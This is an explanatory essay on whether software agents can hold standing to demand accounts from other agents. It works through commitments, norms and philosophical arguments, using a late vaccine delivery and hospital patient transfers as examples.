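# Giving AI agents the standing to demand explanations from other agents

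## What calling an agent to account involves

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation and makes some of the decisions itself. Many agents now deal with agents that somebody else built and owns. When a dealing goes wrong, one side may seek an explanation, but it is entitled to one only if it has standing, the recognised right to call a particular party to account for a particular matter. People have standing towards one another in courts, workplaces and friendships. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have only begun to work on whether software agents should have it too, towards other agents and towards people.

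In a hypothetical case, a clinic's purchasing agent has bought refrigerated vaccine through a supplier's delivery agent. The delivery is due at 14:00, but a human dispatcher changes the route, and the vaccine arrives at 16:10. The clinic's agent needs an explanation for the delay.

The clinic's agent is the account-taker, the party that asks. The delivery agent is the account-giver, the party that has to answer. Its answer is the account, a record of what happened, with reasons, a justification or an excuse. Each agent acts for a principal, the clinic's agent for the clinic and the delivery agent for the supplier. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on permissions for AI agents, borrows more specific roles from law. The delegator assigns a duty, the delegate performs it, and the obligee is entitled to receive the performance. In the vaccine case, the supplier is the delegator, its agent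 is the delegate, and the clinic is the obligee. The clinic is therefore not the delivery agent's boss and cannot open its records the way an employer could, so any permission for the clinic's agent to ask has to come from somewhere else.

The standing to demand an explanation comes from a norm, a rule accepted in a group about what one party may expect of another. The norm could be a term in the contract of sale, a custom of the trade or a statute. (Computer scientists call one common type a commitment, such as "if you pay, I deliver by 14:00".) The norm also sets the scope, meaning the range of matters the account-taker may ask about. The account-taker may presumably ask why the vaccine came more than two hours late and whether it stayed cold, but presumably not for the names of the supplier's other customers, even if an urgent order from one of them caused the delay.

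### The relation and its three phases

Much of the literature starts from a definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His definition involves two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor must explain what it did and justify it, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a single superior, a journalist or a court. It does not have to be the actor's principal, since courts and professional associations question people who never worked for them.

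The political scientist Staffan Lindberg complained that talk of "an actor and a forum" blurs the line between accountability and other limits on an actor's freedom. In his view, one party first hands another some power to decide, then asks for reasons for how it was used. By that standard, the supplier plainly has standing towards its delivery agent, but the clinic's case is weaker. One could argue that the clinic handed over the choice of route when it bought delivery, though that stretches the idea. Bovens's broader definition suits dealings between strangers better, but it does not specify which strangers may ask for an explanation.

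In *The Public Accountability Review*, Schillemans (2013) examined 210 papers from 40 journals in six disciplines and found more agreement than their authors tend to admit. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave a formal definition, but about three quarters of those definitions shared the idea that accountability means answering, after the fact, to others with a legitimate claim in one's work. Many authors also described a process, which Schillemans divides into three phases.

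In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct. The delivery agent sends its times, route and temperature readings, and adds that a dispatcher changed the route. In the debating phase, the account-taker assesses the report and asks for more information, and the account-giver answers and defends its conduct. The clinic's agent might ask why nobody warned the clinic once the delivery could no longer arrive by 14:00, since the dispatcher's decision does not explain the lack of warning. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose a sanction.

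A penalty is only one possible outcome. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, adopt a wider list of remedies from work on public services. The supplier might send a fresh batch, pay compensation, or change its procedures so that every rerouting triggers a message to the customer. An account-taker can call for a change in procedure even after finding that the account-giver did nothing wrong. That could well be the sensible result in the vaccine case, because the delivery agent followed a legitimate instruction but the warning procedure still needs fixing.

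Scholars disagree about whether accountability can exist without the threat of a penalty. In *Two Mechanisms of Accountability*, Ylisalo, Herne and Setälä describe two traditions in the study of democracy, one based on the power to punish or reward and the other on the duty to justify. Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions is essential, but he uses the milder phrase "may face consequences" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish and still gets results, and because forums sometimes give praise. The clinic's agent easily meets that standard if it can place its next order with another supplier. Whether the current supplier also owes money depends on the separate conditions for liability.

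### Requests, complaints and commands

Asking "Why was the delivery late?" can be several different acts. If it is only a request for information, the other side has no obligation to answer. The clinic's agent could look up the vehicle's position on a tracking page, and if the page were down, nobody would have breached a duty. Publishing every log would not create accountability either. Bovens calls transparency only a prerequisite for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a particular forum.

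A complaint alleges a wrong and usually asks for something in return. It is easily confused with a demand for an account, which asks for an explanation. A supplier could settle a complaint by refunding the full price without explaining what happened, but the demand for an account would remain unanswered. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses Clause 61 of the Magna Carta as an early model of accountability. In it, four barons declare the king's offence to him and claim immediate redress, backed by the threat of force. Kun assumes that the king must explain himself, but the words he quotes describe a complaint, since they oblige the king only to put things right.

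A command concerns future action and requires authority over the other party. Someone who says "Take the direct road next time" is not requesting reasons. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, but he places orders, directives and financial incentives outside it because they do not work through explanation and justification. A demand for an account does contain one small command, to answer, so it needs a norm to support it.

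People often dispute whether that norm exists. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, imagines residents who ask a manufacturer what chemicals it releases into their water. The company refuses because no law obliges it to tell them. Johnson treats accountability as a practice that can be half formed. If it required both sides to believe in the duty to explain, anyone could escape it by denying that duty. A demand made before the norm is settled puts pressure on the other side and may help to establish the norm.

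This describes well how such practices grow among people, but it applies less well to software. Residents who keep asking spend their own time on it, so their persistence is some sign that the matter is serious. A program can repeat a demand thousands of times an hour with almost no effort, so the supplier can infer very little from the volume of demands about whether it ought to answer.

### What accountability is for

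Bovens found three purposes for accountability in the literature on government: to let citizens control officials, to prevent concentrations of power, and to help public bodies learn. Cranefield and Oren apply control and learning to software. They argue that an agent that expects questions about a task will give it priority and devote more resources to it. When questioned, the agent can also cite circumstances beyond its control, such as a dispatcher's intervention. They add trust as a purpose, citing research on public administration in which controls make an institution easier to trust if they are impersonal and based on rules.

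Learning is the most attractive of these purposes and perhaps the least studied. Schillemans admits that he and his colleagues once presented it as one of the three main debates in the field. When he counted, he found only a handful of papers on it, some of which he and his colleagues had written.

Cranefield and Oren use a fictional earthquake to show how calling an agent to account might work. A supply robot meets an uncharted hazard and arrives hours late, and the human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot had followed its rule, which allowed a request only when the existing map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. Punishing the robot would not have exposed this faulty rule. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, and also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and put off their maintenance checks. The story also shows that a remedy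 can cause the next failure. A few days later, several drones stop working for lack of maintenance, and the operator's supervisor calls the operator to account.

Cranefield and Oren set aside the purpose of preventing concentrations of power, as probably less relevant to software than to human society. This seems hasty. For Johnson, the purpose of accountability is to constrain power, and a right to demand explanations is itself a form of power. A hospital chain whose agents may question every small courier learns far more about how the couriers run their business than the couriers learn about the hospitals.

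In *Democratic Governance* (1995), the political scientists March and Olsen warned that people who expect to be called to account pay more attention to extraneous matters, become warier of change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren, who report the warning, attribute these effects to human psychology. They concede that designers might build human biases into an agent, but argue that a rational agent able to reason about accountability should not have the problem.

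The reply is not convincing, because caution can be rational. If lateness brings questions and penalties while an early arrival brings no reward, a delivery agent that calculates well will promise 18:00 instead of 14:00, or refuse a detour that would have helped someone else. Cranefield and Oren count this same responsiveness to sanctions as a benefit, under the heading of control. Agents built on language models raise a further doubt, because they are trained on human writing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, accepts that they may respond to disapproval from other agents, and treats the effect on their later conduct as unknown.

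### Agents that ask

Most work on AI and accountability treats AI as something that somebody must answer for. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto, calls for agents to leave structured logs from the user's goal to the final action, so that responsible parties and regulators can trace what happened. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies Bovens's definition to the people behind AI systems. Kun wants users to be protected from a powerful and inscrutable tool.

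Cranefield and Oren, writing in April 2026, propose that an agent should be able to give accounts, demand them from other agents or from people, and use the exchange to improve how it works. They have in mind open systems, where agents with different owners and no common designer interact without a procedure fixed in advance. An agent demanding an account would have to decide when an inquiry is worth opening, question the other party, judge the answer and choose a remedy. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its earthquake story illustrates only half of the proposal, because the operator and the supervisor ask all the questions and no robot calls anyone to account.

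There is a practical case for the missing half, the account-taker's side. Schillemans mentions three doctoral projects at Utrecht which found that accountability often broke down on that side, with account-takers who cared little about the delegated task and did not use their powers. Software would not neglect the role out of boredom, but it might demand far too many explanations. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport. Nobody can reasonably hold the driver to account for taking 25, although 20 was possible. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, the passenger has grounds to ask why, but whether asking is worthwhile may depend on whether they missed an expensive flight. Cranefield and Oren also worry that account-taking agents will add more procedures after each failure, as universities do to their staff.

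Most of their agenda concerns design questions, such as what an agent should record, how the dialogue should run and how to pick a remedy. Engineers can make progress on these by trying to build such a system. Whether anyone should allow it is a moral question, and building one that works would not settle it. Even if the clinic's agent asks precise questions and judges the replies well, the supplier might do no wrong by ignoring it, or the dispatcher, a person who may have had private reasons for the change, might owe a program nothing.

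An agent's abilities are easy to confuse with its standing. Johnson holds that algorithms cannot be actors in accountability because they cannot have beliefs or obligations, explain their behaviour, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Explaining and responding to questions are abilities that can be tested. Having an obligation, or the right to hold someone else to one, also depends on whether other people are willing to recognise it.

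## How commitments and norms create the right to ask

If standing depends on other people's recognition, it matters what they have to recognise. The computer scientists Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh offer an answer for dealings that run through software. In *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), they start with an ordinary expectation, that the last person to leave a meeting room usually turns off the lights. While this is only a habit, someone who finds the lights on may be irritated, but nobody owes them an explanation. Once the group declares it a rule, the last person out is accountable for turning them off.

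Chopra and Singh call such a group an Org, which can be a hospital, a stock exchange or another body whose members interact under shared rules. In their revised version, *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* (2021), the account-taker has standing because it expects certain behaviour from the account-giver, but that expectation must be legitimate within the group.

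The account-taker does not have to outrank the account-giver. A patient can demand an explanation from a hospital that leaked her records, although she outranks no one there. She does not need the power to punish the hospital either, since Chopra and Singh separate accountability from sanction. The clinic needs only a recognised expectation under their view, and the contract of sale supplies one. Its case had looked weak under Lindberg's definition because it had given the supplier hardly any power to decide.

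Relying on someone does not by itself create a right to ask them for an explanation. A person who calls a meeting depends on the guests to turn up, but a guest who never agreed to come does not owe an explanation for staying away. Likewise, the clinic depends on the crews who keep the roads open, but that alone does not entitle it to question them about a closed lane.

### The life cycle of a commitment

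The supplier's promise in the contract is a commitment, which researchers write as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor commits to the creditor that if the antecedent comes true, the consequent will too. In the vaccine case this could be C(supplier, clinic, the clinic pays by 10:00, the vaccine arrives by 14:00). The debtor is the account-giver and the creditor is the account-taker. (The two agents may exchange all the messages, but Chopra and Singh let only people and organisations hold these positions.)

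Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, define the states of a commitment precisely enough for a database to compute them from recorded events. If c is the event that creates the commitment, r the antecedent and u the consequent, the commitment is:

- created when c occurs;
- detached when c and r have both occurred, so that the debtor now owes the result unconditionally;
- discharged when u has occurred, along with c or r;
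- expired when c has occurred but r has not occurred in time;
- violated when c and r have both occurred but u has not occurred in time.

With some invented times for the morning, the vaccine delivery goes through these states as follows.

| Time | Event | State | May the clinic demand an explanation for lateness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The supplier sends its offer | Created | No, the supplier does not yet owe a delivery |
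| 09:20 | The clinic pays | Detached | No, the supplier still has time |
| 12:30 | The dispatcher changes the route | Detached | No, the deadline has not passed |
| 14:00 | No vaccine has arrived | Violated | Yes |
| 16:10 | The vaccine arrives | Violated | Yes |

The clinic's standing to ask about the delay therefore begins at 14:00, even if the change of route made the delay certain by 12:30. To ask sooner, the clinic would need a second commitment from the supplier, such as a commitment to report any serious delay within ten minutes of learning of it. The supplier would have violated that commitment at 12:40, and the clinic could have asked about the missing warning 80 minutes before the delivery was late.

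If the clinic had not paid by 10:00, the commitment would have expired, and the supplier would have had no delay to explain. *Tosca* (2017), a later paper on commitments and message protocols, makes the same distinction between expiry and violation. In its example, a merchant's commitment expires if the customer fails to pay within ten units of time after the quote, and the merchant violates it by failing to ship within five units after the payment.

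Either party can also end a commitment early. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013), the creditor can release the debtor, and the debtor can cancel. If the clinic found vaccine elsewhere at noon and released the supplier, there would be no violation at 14:00. The supplier could cancel without fault until the clinic paid. If it cancelled at 13:00, after the payment, it would violate the commitment at once, and the clinic could ask for an explanation then, an hour before the deadline.

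It is less clear when the clinic's standing ends. The delivery at 16:10 does not end it, because the vaccine came outside the agreed interval. Release cannot end it either, because Meneguzzi and colleagues allow release only for an active commitment and treat violation as final. The life cycle would therefore let the clinic ask about the delay even ten years later. The parties would have to set a limit themselves, perhaps with a clause that closes the matter after thirty days or once the clinic accepts an explanation.

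If the clinic has forty open orders, a record that it paid and that some vaccine arrived does not show which order the supplier has filled. Chopra and Singh give each quote, payment and shipment an identifier and link them to one another, so the clinic can ask about a particular delivery.

### Promises that others can check

All these states follow from events that both sides can observe. Designers of early languages for software agents often defined a message by the sender's state of mind instead. In Arcol, a language from France Télécom, an agent could inform another of a fact only if it believed the fact and thought that the other did not. Singh objected in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that such definitions do not suit agents built by different people, because there is no uniform way to determine what those agents believe or intend.

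Suppose the supplier's agent writes "We will deliver by 14:00". If the meaning depends on intention, the supplier can later argue that its agent never intended to meet that time and so promised nothing. To reply, the clinic would have to inspect the agent's program, which may contain nothing that anyone could identify as an intention. On Singh's view, the message creates a commitment because of the conventions under which the parties deal, just as signing a lease binds a tenant whatever the tenant had in mind. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) applies this idea to the whole life cycle of a commitment, which progresses through dealings between the parties and never through one party's private reasoning. The clinic can therefore check whether the supplier kept its commitment without seeing the agent's program.

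This works only if the parties agree beforehand which messages count as commitments. A language model could easily write "should be with you around two", and it would be hard to say whether that was a promise. The clinic can use public commitments to establish that the supplier owed a delivery by 14:00 and failed to make it, but it also wants to know why. The reason may lie in what the supplier's agent considered at 12:30, which is private.

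In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried commitments on teams of language-model agents. An agent that needs help proposes a piece of work to another agent, which can accept, decline or negotiate. Once they agree, the second agent has to do the work and report any important changes. Unlike the creditor in the basic definition, the first agent also has duties. It has to monitor the work, check the result and step in if something fails. Either agent may ask the other questions within the agreed scope.

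The researchers tested this on Claw-Eval, a benchmark with tasks that involve several services and deliberate failures. They divided the tools among the agents so that none could finish a task alone. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the teams scored 72.8, against 66.5 for the best rival method. When the researchers removed the life cycle, the score fell to 56.6. A separate responsibility score, which combines task completion with measures of whether agents report failures, change course and succeed in getting round them, fell further, from 82.8 to 47.8. Nguyen and colleagues found a strong correlation between responsibility and task performance, but some of it arises because completing more tasks raises both scores.

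This is good evidence that commitments help agents organise work, but only weak evidence that they give agents standing to demand explanations. The agents shared a mission and had no obvious reason to hide a failure, and the researchers did not measure how well the agents explained themselves. Nguyen and colleagues also write that their mechanism does not replace human accountability.

### Claims, permissions, prohibitions and powers

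Chopra and Singh call a promise to bring something about, such as delivering by 14:00, a practical commitment. They also recognise dialectical commitments, which are claims that something is true. A seller makes one by stating that it owns the goods, and the supplier makes one by stating on arrival that the vaccine stayed cold throughout. A party that makes either kind of commitment is accountable to the other party. If the vaccine did not stay cold, the supplier has broken its dialectical commitment, however hard it tried.

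The clinic can tell from a clock that a delivery is late, but it may need the supplier's readings to discover that the vaccine got warm. If it had to prove a violation before asking for an explanation, it would already need the information it was asking for. The life cycle has no state for a suspected violation. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) describes a case in which suspicion is enough. A lender's algorithm rejects worthy black applicants although it does not use race as a criterion. A regulator calls the lender to account and clears it after finding that it neither broke a fair-lending norm nor acted negligently. The lender still had to answer because the norms applied to it.

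Three other types of norm create standing. One is authorization, in which one party permits another to do something and must answer for it if the permission turns out to be useless. If the supplier authorizes the clinic's agent to read the van's temperature sensor and the sensor refuses the connection, the supplier owes the clinic an explanation. Similarly, an employer who grants access to a building is the natural person to ask when the door stays locked, even though people usually watch the person who receives a permission.

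A prohibition makes the prohibited party accountable to the party that imposed it. If the clinic forbids the supplier to disclose its orders, the supplier must answer to the clinic for any disclosure. Chopra and Singh argue that software can enforce an authorization, whereas only social means, such as sanctions, can enforce a prohibition. This seems too strong, because software can block many forbidden acts. But they are right that software can rarely block every way to break a prohibition, since an employee of the supplier could read the orders to someone over the telephone.

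A power is the ability to change the norms. For example, the contract might let the clinic cancel an order by giving notice. Because the supplier granted this power, it has to answer to the clinic if it ignores the notice and sends the vaccine anyway. Having a power does not make every use of it permissible. A radiologist may empower a trainee to issue diagnoses but permit the trainee to use that power only for patients who come in for routine examinations.

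### Patient transfers in a hospital

Chopra and Singh applied these norms to Abraham and Reddy's earlier study of patient transfers from Emergency to Neurosciences at a 501-bed academic hospital with about 50,000 emergency visits a year. After a physician ordered a transfer, a third department, Inpatient Access, assigned a bed and notified the charge nurses in Emergency and Neurosciences. Emergency then passed on the patient's details before moving the patient.

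Abraham and Reddy found ten problems with this process. The proposals in the table are from 2021, and one of them covers two problems.

| Problem | Who would answer to whom, and for what |
|---|---|
| Inpatient Access alone decides on beds, and some transfers are inappropriate | Inpatient Access to both departments, for respecting their reasonable constraints |
| Emergency wants fast turnover, while inpatient departments put long-term care first | The hospital to the patient, and each department to the hospital, for adequate care |
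| Patients arrive poorly kept or with incomplete lab work | Emergency to the patient, for complete lab work; the hospital to its staff, for letting them decline excessive work |
| Emergency's nurse has to wait until the Neurosciences nurse can take a report | Neurosciences to Emergency, for letting it upload the report |
| After a delay, Emergency's nurse forgets details | Emergency to Neurosciences, for uploading the report promptly |
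| Departments fail to report free beds | Neurosciences to the hospital, for updating the information at once |
| Emergency transfers patients without telling Inpatient Access, and patients arrive at Neurosciences unexpectedly (two problems) | Both departments to Inpatient Access, for giving notice of transfers |
| Everyone can see the bed data, which leads to quarrels and refused transfers | Everyone to the patient, for acting in the patient's best interests |
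| The records software does not tell nurses about transfer orders | The IT operator to the hospital, for sending notifications |

Many of these duties are between departments that have no authority over each other. The patient, whom the original study treated as something to be moved, is now someone others must answer to. If the software fails to send a notification, the hospital can question the operator.

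The proposals look more useful when compliance is easy to check, as with a duty to upload a report promptly. A duty to act in the patient's best interests is so vague that both sides of a quarrel could claim to have fulfilled it. Chopra and Singh themselves want norms to be clear, ideally enough that people can judge objectively whether someone has broken them.

The method also leaves a lot to the judgment of the person applying it. To address the problem of poorly prepared patients, Chopra and Singh proposed in 2014 that Emergency should answer to the receiving departments for a complete report. In 2021, they made Emergency answer to the patient for complete lab work. Both versions are sensible, but they give different parties the right to ask, and the method doesn't determine which is better.

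No hospital adopted the requirements as part of the work, and nobody measured whether they would make transfers faster or safer. Chopra and Singh acknowledge that the requirements may not prevent the problems, since nobody can force independent parties to comply. Some nurses had not reported free beds because they wanted to avoid an hour of cumbersome work near the end of a shift. A new duty to report free beds would give the hospital grounds to ask why a report was missing, but it would not shorten the work.

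### Tracing an action and answering for it

Some computer scientists use "accountability" more narrowly, to mean the ability to trace who did what. Chopra and Singh hold that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

They argue that it is unnecessary because a patient may hold a hospital to account for a loss of privacy even if an untraceable attacker or a broken machine caused it. Chopra and Singh similarly describe a customer who holds a network provider to account for a lost connection, even though a third party attacked the network. The hospital and the provider have to answer because of what they owed, whatever caused the failure. Likewise, the clinic can demand an explanation from the supplier without knowing that a dispatcher exists.

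The argument correctly identifies who has to answer, but the answer may not be very useful. A hospital without records could only reply that it does not know what happened. Even Chopra and Singh's view requires some visibility, since they consider accountability meaningless if the account-taker cannot observe what it is owed. The clinic has to be able to see when the vaccine arrived, but not who changed the route.

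To show that traceability is not sufficient, they imagine that Alice gets Bob to act on her behalf. The trace leads to Bob, but Alice remains accountable for the norms she violated. This example is less convincing, because a fuller trace would include Alice's request to Bob. Their theory suggests a better argument. Suppose the supplier's log identifies the dispatcher and the minute of the change. The clinic still cannot tell whether it may question the dispatcher, the supplier or nobody at all. That depends on what these parties owe the clinic, which even a perfect record of their actions could omit.

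### What happens after the violation

The life cycle doesn't cover the debate, the judgment or any change in procedure that follows the supplier's violation of the commitment. Cranefield and Oren agree that norms and commitments are important, but argue that they capture only part of accountability. In the debate, the clinic's agent might ask what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether an earlier warning would have let the clinic collect the vaccine itself. The agent's judgment would have to take earlier judgments into account.

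In an earlier paper, Cranefield, Oren and a colleague wanted agents to explain their reasoning, argue about it and adapt. Chopra and Singh had already replied to that paper, agreeing that these abilities are useful for agents that have to meet accountability requirements. On this view, the norm determines who may ask and about what, and designers have to make their agents good at asking and answering. This division is reasonable where standing is concerned, because a clinic with a clumsy agent has as much right to an explanation as a clinic with a skilled one.

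The formal definitions are less useful for judging explanations. Chopra and Singh describe a physician who misses one patient's appointment because of another's emergency. The first patient may trust the physician more after hearing the reason. But the physician would have violated the commitment just as much by playing golf, and the definitions do not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. The clinic's agent could compute from its database that it may ask for an explanation, but not whether it should be satisfied with the reply.

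The objection about learning is only partly right. Chopra and Singh suggest that after clearing the lender, the regulator could close the loophole in the norms, or require lenders to monitor their results and report every quarter. They call this kind of revision governance. It matters most when everyone follows the rules and the result is still bad. They mention the 2010 Flash Crash in the US stock markets, after which investigators did not find that any firm had broken a rule.

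Cranefield and Oren have a more local process in mind, in which the supplier and the clinic could improve their procedures as a direct result of the exchange. They too would use norms to express many of the results, and they expect norms to guide what an agent records, which questions are in scope and whether the account-giver is liable. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, and is mostly about how much work remains once the norms are in place.

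### Who agreed to the norms

Chopra and Singh's account depends heavily on the word "legitimate". In the simplest case, a party joins a group by taking on a role and accepts the requirements that come with it. This fits the supplier and the clinic, which both signed a contract, but it fits the hospital less well. Chopra and Singh imagine that the hospital would have negotiated with a union or a labour board over its staff's right to decline work. They do not say how a patient, perhaps unconscious on arrival, could have influenced the norms.

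As part of governance, Chopra and Singh ask whether a system's designers identified and engaged everyone with a stake in it. For driverless cars, their list of stakeholders includes owners, manufacturers, garages, insurers and the general public. But their definition of an ethical system does not require any of these people to take part. A system is ethical at a given time, from the point of view of a set of values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values. An online marketplace could therefore impose norms on its couriers without consulting them and still meet the definition, as long as the values used were its own.

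This could easily happen with software agents. The marketplace might require every courier's agent to answer any question from any buyer's agent, and couriers that could not afford to leave would accept. The buyers would then have standing under the group's rules, although the couriers had no real say in them.

People outside a group have the opposite problem. The residents in Johnson's example want to know what chemicals a factory releases, but they have no contract or shared organisation with the company that entitles them to ask. They can turn to the state as a wider group, but they gain standing only once it recognises their expectation. Chopra and Singh accept that new requirements can grow out of experience, but treat how this happens as outside their paper's scope. Their account is therefore much more useful to parties like the supplier and the clinic, which have already settled what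 they owe each other, than to the residents.

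## Whether a software agent can hold that right itself

When the clinic's agent asks why the vaccine was late, it may be passing on the clinic's demand or making its own. The difference matters mainly when the clinic no longer cares about the answer, or when the supplier objects that it owes explanations to its customers but not to their software.

There are three main views. On the persons-only view, only people and organisations have standing, and software merely serves them. On the lent-standing view, an agent may exercise its principal's standing, much as a lawyer does for a client. On the own-standing view, an agent with the right abilities can have its own standing to demand explanations.

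### Only people and organisations

Chopra and Singh hold the persons-only view. Their argument from 2014 has three premises:

1. Accountability holds between autonomous parties, each of which is free to break an expectation and may then have to answer for it.
2. The autonomous parties are legal persons, meaning people and organisations.
3. Software is not a legal person.

Software therefore can neither owe an account nor be owed one. Chopra and Singh think it makes little sense to say that a program that schedules meetings is accountable to the person calling a meeting, even though she depends on it. If an organisation requires strong passwords, either the operator or the user must answer for a weak one, because some principal must always be accountable. Similarly, a firm that trades on a stock exchange answers to the exchange for every order its trading system sends, however complex the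 algorithm.

These examples are convincing, but they are all about giving accounts. They show that the supplier cannot use its delivery agent to avoid accountability. Chopra and Singh extend their conclusion to account-takers without a separate argument, which leaves open whether the clinic's agent can ask a question in its own right.

The premise that autonomous parties are legal persons is also closer to a definition than a finding. It suits a meeting scheduler, which decides very little, but an agent that chooses suppliers, negotiates terms and rejects poor excuses has much more freedom to break an expectation. Legislatures decide who counts as a legal person, so a statute could make the third premise false.

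### Standing on loan

The lent-standing view also needs three premises, but weaker ones: the clinic has standing under its contract with the supplier, someone who has standing may let another party exercise it, and a software agent can send the questions and assess the replies. If all three are true, a question from the clinic's agent counts as a question from the clinic, and a supplier that ignores the agent is ignoring its customer.

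Law already separates having a claim from pressing it. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the philosopher Darwall (2007) notes that under the rule of law, victims generally have to pursue compensation through the courts. The claim still belongs to the victim, who decides whether to make it.

The right lent to an agent can be narrow or broad. A lawyer follows the client's instructions and stops when the client drops the case. An auditor often follows a brief that the managers being audited cannot change. The clinic could use its agent like a lawyer, while a health regulator might appoint an agent to act like an auditor and question every vaccine supplier. But neither can lend a right it does not have, so if the clinic has no right to know the driver's medical history, its agent has none either.

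A general authorisation from the clinic should be enough to make the agent's questions the clinic's own, provided that the supplier can verify it. A supplier might object that nobody at the clinic decided to ask this particular question, since the clinic only switched on an agent that questions suppliers whenever it sees fit. But the trading firm in the stock exchange example has to answer for orders that no employee saw, because it chose to trade through the system, and the same reasoning should apply to the clinic.

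Chopra and Singh could accept all of this, since the clinic remains the account-taker. The dispute is over whether an agent could have standing that nobody delegated to it.

### Standing of its own

The agents that Cranefield and Oren propose would open inquiries, question other parties and judge the answers. One can turn this proposal into an argument for the own-standing view:

1. An account-taker is a party that does these things within norms that both sides accept.
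2. A software agent could do them.
3. Whoever can do what an account-taker does can be an account-taker.

Cranefield and Oren support the first two premises, though the second has yet to be demonstrated. They propose a simulated rescue operation to test whether agents can start an inquiry at the right time and recognise a sound explanation. They also suggest that language models could help with judgments and remedies, since the models' training data must include many examples of people calling one another to account.

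They do not defend the third premise, and it is doubtful. Many people are able to do a judge's work but don't have a judge's authority. The role Cranefield and Oren describe also includes considerable power, because an account-taker's judgment may create new norms for the account-giver or even for every agent in the system. Being good at asking questions does not seem enough to give an agent that power.

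An argument in *Robot rights in joint action* (Löhr, 2022) could fill this gap. Löhr starts with the small entitlements people have when they do things together. If Arnold and Anita are hiking and Arnold leaves without a word, Anita is entitled to an explanation or an apology when they next meet, and no court has to enforce this. Löhr thinks she would still be entitled to complain if she behaved exactly as before but had no conscious experience. Finally, he replaces her with a robot that behaves the same way. If the robot is building a house with Arnold, criticises him for buying the wrong wood and refuses to continue, it seems to Löhr to have "genuine standing to demand" the right wood.

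According to Löhr, a robot would qualify only if it could tell justified criticism from unjustified criticism, respond to both criticism and praise, and refuse to cooperate. The ability to refuse is especially important because a robot that keeps cooperating whatever its partner does sets no conditions for working together.

The argument depends on Löhr's suggestion that words of praise and criticism are used correctly when they serve their usual purpose, which is mainly to help people cooperate. If they serve the same purpose between a person and a robot, the robot has the entitlements that those words presuppose. Löhr calls the suggestion "not implausible" but doesn't try to prove it, so his conclusion is modest.

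### What a demand takes for granted

Darwall's work gives a reason to doubt that usefulness can establish standing. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by showing him that you are in pain, and a whimper might be enough. He would then have a reason to relieve the pain, as would anyone else who could. Or you could demand that he get off. He can accept that demand as valid only if he accepts your authority to make it, and then he must also accept that you may complain if he doesn't move.

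Darwall calls the reason created by such a demand second-personal, because it depends on what one party may require of another. He defines practical authority, valid demands, responsibility to someone, and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. Having authority over someone, for example, means being able to make valid demands that they are responsible to you for meeting. Darwall argues that because these four ideas form a closed circle, no premise from outside it can establish any of them. It may be very useful for software agents to have standing, but that alone does not show that they have it.

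Löhr could fairly reply that he is describing what makes it correct to say that someone has a right, not inferring the right from its benefits. But this reply depends entirely on the assumption about language that he does not defend.

Darwall also argues that anyone who makes a demand presupposes a basic authority that both parties share, which rests on their ability to hold themselves and each other to account. He calls this ability second-personal competence. In his example, a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. The private cannot give orders to the sergeant, but the sergeant has to assume that he can recognise her authority and hold himself to the order. Otherwise she would only be using the threat of detention to make him comply.

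A delivery agent that answers a clinic's questions only because a marketplace would otherwise suspend it resembles an army private who fears detention but recognises no authority. The clinic gets its explanation whether or not the agent recognises its authority to ask. Whether any software has second-personal competence depends on what the term requires. An agent might be able to recognise that a rule applies to it and act accordingly. But Darwall connects holding people responsible with blame, guilt and resentment, and it is far from clear that software has any of these.

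This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because Darwall is concerned with moral demands. *Bipolar Obligation* (Darwall 2013) studies duties that one party owes to another, such as the duty to keep a promise. Following the philosopher Michael Thompson, Darwall notes that the same pattern of duties and rights appears in law, custom and even games, but he sets these aside because they can exist without giving anyone a genuine reason to comply. A marketplace could still give a buyer's agent standing under its own rules to question a seller's agent. A seller's agent that ignored the question would break the rules, whether or not it wronged the buyer's agent. A right of this kind would be enough for most commercial purposes.

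### Companies as a precedent

The law already gives rights to many entities that are not human. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies, universities and states are themselves agents, because social scientists cannot explain these organizations' behavior without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. He suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence made of people instead of electronics.

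List considers an agent fit to be held responsible if it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond to that judgment, has the information it needs to do so or reasonable access to it, and has control over what it chooses. Well-organised companies can meet these conditions through procedures such as ethics committees. List calls such companies "conversable", a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit, because others can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back. He sees no barrier in principle to conversable software, although he did not claim that any existed when he wrote.

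Companies also have the right to demand that others fulfil their obligations, and to sue those who do not. List argues that companies could not fill their role in the economy without such rights, and that some AI systems may come to need similar ones. He cites a 2017 European Parliament report that recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

A company differs from an AI system in that its questions come from people who understand them. Its ability to give and take reasons may therefore come from its members, and an AI system has no members. List replies that it does not matter how an entity responds to reasons, as long as it does. This seems right for questioning a supplier, where the clinic cares about the quality of the questions and not how its agent arrived at them.

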